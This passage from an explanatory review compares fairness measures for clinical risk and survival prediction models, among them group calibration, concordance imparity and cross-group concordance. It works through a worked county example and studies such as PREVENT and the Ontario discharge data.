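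Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which uses a penalty, may exaggerate the harm to performance. With a penalty, the amount of unfairness that remains depends on the training, whereas a constraint limits it directly, for example by minimising the loss among all models whose F_G is at most 0.05. Constraints might reach the same fairness with less harm. But no method of equalising group averages can avoid the minimum rise in the Brier score that results from unequal outcome rates.

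### Aiming at other targets

The same training method works for any measure, including criteria that depend on outcomes. Foryciarz, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating algorithmic fairness in the presence of clinical guidelines*, imposed equalised odds on models of ten-year cardiovascular risk. American guidelines on cholesterol-lowering drugs use fixed levels of that risk, so a prediction is useful only if it is accurate near those levels. The constraint made error rates more equal by miscalibrating the predicted risks, both overall and at the treatment thresholds. Recalibrating the model separately for each group improved calibration at one of the relevant thresholds for every group but widened the differences in error rates. The recalibrated model is better for a doctor who follows the guidelines, even though it would do worse in an audit of error rates.

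A penalty on averages can also do little harm if it has the right target. Zink and Rose (2020), in *Fair regression for health care spending*, studied the formulas that set how much American health insurers receive for each member. These formulas predict too little spending for some groups, such as people with mental illness, which gives insurers a reason to discourage them from joining. They added fairness terms to the regression that pull a group's average prediction towards the group's own average spending. In one comparison, this improved group fairness by 98% and reduced overall fit by only 4%.

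Both F_G and Zink and Rose's method shift a group's average prediction. F_G shifts it toward the population average, which is the wrong target for any group whose true average differs. Zink and Rose's method instead reduces the group's average calibration error, which would already be zero for a perfect model.

Recent work on survival has also moved away from averages. *Equitable Survival Prediction* (2025) describes fairness-aware survival modelling (FASM), which targets the ranking of patients within and across groups. A model may rank a Black patient who goes on to die as lower risk than a White patient who survives, which matters when both are on the same waiting list and the ranking decides who goes first. On SEER breast cancer data, FASM made these errors more equal between groups over ten years of follow-up and ranked patients about as well overall as ordinary survival models did.

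## Fairness measures that compare predictions with outcomes

FASM, like most measures proposed to make up for F_G leaving out outcomes, requires data on who died and when. Some of these measures check calibration and others check ranking, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### A repair that still compares predictions

In 2022, Rahman and Purushotham made the smallest change. According to Hu and Chen, they modified Keya and colleagues' definitions to account for observed times and censoring, and extended them to models other than Cox's. Their measures use outcome data to help select whose predictions to compare, but they still compare predictions with each other.

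Two people add to the measure only if their predictions differ by more than a tolerance constant multiplied by the distance between their features. A model that gives everybody the same or nearly the same prediction therefore scores zero, regardless of patients' outcomes. This is probably why Hu and Chen's heuristic model scored zero on the blood test data. The score also depends on the features' units. Recording age in months instead of years increases the distance between people of different ages, which allows larger gaps between their predictions, unless the analyst standardises the features first.

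### Calibration in each group

Suppose a registry covers two counties, East and West, with 100 people in each, and 20 people in each county enter a nursing home within a year. Three models give them these risks:

| Model | East, the 20 who enter | East, the other 80 | West, the 20 who enter | West, the other 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West overstated | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| West unranked | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
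| Same for all | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A group's average calibration error can be calculated from just predicted probabilities, outcomes and group labels. Together with the outcome rates, it accounts for the group's deviation in F_G. The first model's average prediction for West is 0.50 and West's outcome rate is 0.20, so the error is +0.30. For East, the error is zero.

The result for East is zero even though the model made two large errors. All 20 people with a predicted risk of 0.40 went into a home, and none of the 80 people with a predicted risk of 0.15 did. The model understated the first risk by 0.60 and overstated the second by 0.15. These errors cancel because four times as many people have the lower score.

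A calibration curve prevents this. The analyst divides a group's members into bins by score and plots the share who had the event in each bin against the bin's average score. The expected calibration error summarizes the curve as the average distance between these two values, weighted by the number of people in each bin. For East it is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.24.

This number tends to be higher in small groups, which is a serious fault in a fairness measure. Suppose everyone has a risk of about 20% and the model predicts it correctly. If a group of 100 people is split into ten bins of 10, chance alone moves the observed share in each bin about 0.10 away from the prediction. In a group of 10,000, the difference is about 0.01. An auditor would therefore measure a calibration error about ten times larger in the small group, even though the model predicts risk correctly in both.

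Petersen and colleagues combined two existing remedies in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*. One corrects the squared gap in each bin for chance. The other uses the largest number of bins for which the curve still rises from each bin to the next and each bin has at least 10 people. In simulations with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people, the combined estimator depended less on sample size than the others they tried.

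A better estimator can't make up for too little data. When Petersen and colleagues applied it to young offenders in Catalonia, the test set had about 930 people. Across 41 overlapping groups of at least 100 people, the uncertainty was so large that they could conclude almost nothing about fairness. Results were clearer for a depression model built on a national registry, with about 160,000 people in the test set. Its overall calibration error was below 0.01, but some groups, which tended to be small, were clearly worse calibrated than others.

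Survival data need another step because censoring leaves some outcomes unobserved. One simple check is van Houwelingen's alpha, which divides the number of events observed in a group by the number the model predicted over its members' follow-up. A value of 1 means that the model predicted as many events as were observed.

In *Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis*, Thrasher, Kotlowski and colleagues (2026) check the whole period instead. They use the Kaplan–Meier curve, a standard estimate of the share of people still free of the event at each time, which counts censored people until their follow-up ends. For each group, they measure how far this curve diverges from the average of the model's predicted curves. They repeat the calculation on 1,000 resamples and call the model biased if the 95% interval for the difference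 in divergence between two groups excludes zero.

Thrasher and colleagues chose this method over the older Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, partly because that statistic is unreliable in small groups. However, their method may have some of the same problem. A Kaplan–Meier curve from a small group is noisy, so it will usually differ more from the predictions than a large group's curve would, even when the predictions are correct.

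### Recalibrating everyone together

A hospital that finds its scores too high or too low can correct them without retraining the model. The usual correction applies one curve to all patients, which can leave groups further apart.

Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, found this in 8.9 million hospital admissions of people aged 65 or over in Ontario. They predicted which patients would have a delayed discharge, that is, who would stay in hospital after they no longer needed acute care. Their better model ranked patients well, with a concordance index of 0.82, but its scores were far too high. This was probably because they had balanced the training data between patients with and without delays, although only about 9% of admissions had a delayed discharge.

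They corrected the scores by Platt scaling, which fits a single S-shaped curve from score to probability. The Brier score fell from 0.175 to 0.069 and the expected calibration error from 0.323 to 0.138, but the calibration gaps between groups widened. The researchers measured these gaps as the ratio of one group's calibration error to the other's, and treated ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable. The ratios for sex and for residential instability, an area measure that reflects things like living alone or renting, often fell outside this range.

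Fitting separate curves for women and men made their errors almost equal but did less to even out errors across levels of residential instability. Fitting separate curves by residential instability worked best overall. It brought the ratio for sex to 0.975 but left the ratios for rural residence and residential instability between 1.21 and 1.36. The study reports no confidence intervals, so some differences between methods may be noise.

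The ratio between two groups' errors can also rise when predictions improve for both groups and the difference between their errors shrinks. For example, if the errors fall from 0.33 and 0.30 to 0.12 and 0.10, the ratio rises from 1.1 to 1.2. The overall error in Ontario fell by more than half, so this effect may explain part of the widening. Publishing each group's error would show whether it does.

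### Ranking within each group

Ranking measures depend only on the order of the scores, so they avoid the scale problems of F_G. They are also easier to reconcile with calibration than the balance conditions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. Petersen and colleagues give an example of two groups with outcome rates of one third and two thirds, where the scores are perfectly calibrated and have the same concordance index in both groups. The researchers therefore want a risk score to have both properties.

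Zhang and Weiss (2022), in *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*, proposed concordance imparity, the largest gap between groups in the concordance index. Computing it requires each person's score, group, observed time and censoring status. In the county example, the "West unranked" model has a concordance index of 1 in East and 0.5 in West, so its concordance imparity is 0.5, even though its average scores are exactly right in both counties.

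Descriptions of the measure differ on which pairs of people it includes. Hu and Chen say only that each group gets a quantity similar to the concordance index. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, interpret it as comparing rankings within each group. On that reading, the "West overstated" model has an imparity of zero because it ranks everyone correctly within each county.

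Wang and colleagues show why with a simple score, r = β₁·G + β₂·Z, where G is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, and Z is another feature. For two people in the same group, β₁ cancels out of the difference between their scores, so a modeller could make β₁ as large as they liked without changing either group's index.

Thrasher and colleagues adapted the measure to models that predict a survival curve but no single risk score. A pair counts as correctly ranked if the model gave the person who had the event first a lower probability of survival at that time than the other person. Two predicted curves can cross, so the order of a pair can depend on the time at which they are compared.

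### Ranking across groups

A waiting list also ranks people from different groups against each other, and the "West overstated" model does this badly. It gives West residents who never enter a home a higher score (0.45) than East residents who do (0.40). If the programme had 40 places, it would give all of them to West residents, including 20 who didn't need them, and none to the 20 East residents who would later enter a home.

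Wang and colleagues measure this with a cross-group concordance index. For groups a and b, it is the probability that the model ranks a member of a above a member of b, given that the member of a has the event first:

xCI(a, b) = P(r_i > r_j | T_i < T_j, i in a, j in b)

Here r is the score and T the time of the event. Swapping the groups gives a second index, and the difference between the two shows which group the model favours. The ordinary index weights each direction by its number of comparable pairs, so a model can have a good overall index even if it badly ranks the pairs in which members of one group have the event first, provided those pairs are rare.

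The difference can be large, as in the blood test data. In a Cox model that included sex, the index was 0.80 when a man died before a woman and 0.43, worse than chance, when a woman died before a man. Removing sex from the model made the values 0.64 and 0.63 and barely changed the ranking within each sex. Wang and colleagues then altered all the women's blood results in a way that indirectly revealed sex. On the altered data, the values for the model without sex were 0.77 and 0.46.

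In a Cox model of stroke risk trained on three long-running American studies, the within-group indices were close, at 0.72 for Black participants and 0.75 for White participants. The cross-group index was 0.83 for pairs in which the Black participant had a stroke first and 0.62 for pairs in which the White participant did.

A correct model can show these differences. In the earlier example of two groups with risks of 0.10 and 0.40, the cross-group index is 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, although both predictions are correct. A perfectly calibrated model thus gets the worst possible cross-group difference when groups differ enough in risk, and F_G has the same fault. Raising β₁ improves the ranking in one direction and worsens it in the other, so a modeller can close the gap only by moving the group's scores, which may make them less accurate.

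Wang and colleagues also tested the PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association developed to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease. The equations are separate for women and men and leave out race. In about 20,000 American patients, the index for all cardiovascular disease was 0.825 among women and 0.745 among men. For pairs of one man and one woman, it was 0.815 when the man had the event first and 0.755 when the woman did. The equations therefore ranked risk more accurately among women than among men, but when both sexes were ranked together, they were somewhat more likely to correctly place a man above a woman than a woman above a man. The within-group figures alone don't show this second difference.

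The number of figures grows quickly with the number of groups. Four groups have 16 indices and 72 possible differences between them. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) therefore compute one index for each group, using every comparable pair that includes at least one of its members. They applied it to PREVENT's predictions of atherosclerotic disease, which comes from narrowed arteries, in 166,088 patients. They treated the outcome both as a time to the event and as a yes or no.

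| Group | Index within the group | Group-level index, time to event | Group-level index, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.785 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.789 |

The within-group indices hardly differ, while the group-level indices differ a good deal. But the group-level differences run in opposite directions in the two versions. With event times, the model ranks Hispanic and Asian patients most accurately, and with yes-or-no outcomes it ranks them least accurately. The direction also reverses for insurance, where the group-level index for patients with public insurance was 0.630 in one version and 0.825 in the other. The researchers call the two patterns related but not identical, which seems to understate the difference. Until someone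 explains the reversal, it would be unwise to use either version to decide which group PREVENT treats unfairly.

A single index per group also does not show the direction of the errors. For the "West overstated" model, the group-level index is 0.67 for both counties, so comparing them shows no difference. The table compares the measures on the three models.

| Measure | West overstated | West unranked | Same for all |
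|---|---|---|---|
| F_G | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest average calibration error | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap between the indices within each county | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cross-group index, East resident enters | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Cross-group index, West resident enters | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Gap between group-level indices | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

The model that gives everybody the same risk has no gap on any measure, although it is useless for choosing whom to help.

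### Which measures detect planted bias

Sonabend and colleagues tested eight survival measures by deliberately damaging data. They randomly split each of 29 published datasets into two halves and left one half unchanged. In the other half, they either shuffled some people's features, to imitate poor records, or deleted those people, to imitate a group that researchers neglected to recruit. The share of people affected ranged from none to 90%. They then trained a random survival forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on each half and recorded the gap in each measure between the two halves. A measure passed if its gap grew reliably with the amount of damage.

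The concordance index passed both tests. Its average gap rose from 0.034 to 0.138 as the share of shuffled people went from none to 90%, and from 0.032 to 0.116 with deletion. A Brier score adjusted for censoring and a similar logarithmic score also passed both. Van Houwelingen's alpha detected deletion well, with a gap that rose from 0.028 to 0.270, but the gap rose only to 0.036 with shuffling. A finer calibration test, which examines the whole distribution of predictions, detected neither shuffling nor deletion.

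The concordance index had an advantage here, because shuffling features directly destroys the ranking it measures. The researchers didn't test a uniform overstatement of one group's risk, which would have left every within-group index unchanged. They also didn't test F_G, which would probably have missed the shuffling, since a model trained on scrambled records can still predict the right average. In undamaged data, the index differed by about 0.03 between two random halves of the same dataset, so a gap of that size can arise by chance.

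### What a review of the measures recommends

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, searched a decade of literature and found 62 fairness measures in 41 studies. Of those measures, 47 depend on outcomes, 33 require a decision threshold, and only 18 came from work on healthcare. The version published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 lists 63 measures in 42 publications.

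Only one measure, subgroup net benefit, concerns clinical utility, or whether using the model leads to better decisions. It is a version of a standard measure that counts correct treatments and subtracts unnecessary ones, with each unnecessary treatment weighted by the odds at the treatment threshold (0.25 for a threshold of 0.20).

In the earlier example, doctors treated everyone whose score was above 0.20. By the standard formula, using the true risks gave a net benefit per person of 0.014 in the low-rate group and 0.148 in the high-rate group. Adjusting the scores to equalise the group averages reduced these to −0.005 and 0.113. The example also shows why equal net benefit would be a poor target, since a group with fewer events has less to gain from treatment.

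Matos and colleagues judge equal average scores usable with caution if nobody expects the groups to differ in risk, but object that analysts usually report the averages without any measure of uncertainty. Among the survival versions, they advise against three measures that appear to be those of Keya and colleagues, including F_G, and against the censoring-based ones, until researchers have validated them further. They also advise against concordance imparity and the cross-group index for yes-or-no outcomes because of a lack of evidence and detail, which the 2026 work on cross-group concordance only partly supplies. The only ranking measure they recommend is a comparison of the ordinary within-group index, paired with a calibration check. They also want a calibration curve for every group.

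Matos and colleagues also question parity as the goal. A model with indices of 0.90 and 0.80 for two groups has the same gap as one with 0.70 and 0.60, but the second may be too poor to use for either group. They suggest setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead. Wang and colleagues similarly note that a modeller can close a gap during training by ranking the better-served group worse, and they suggest reporting the lowest index among all the group pairs. A model that gives everybody the same risk has a lowest index of 0.50, no better than chance, so it would fail a minimum standard even though it passes every comparison of gaps.
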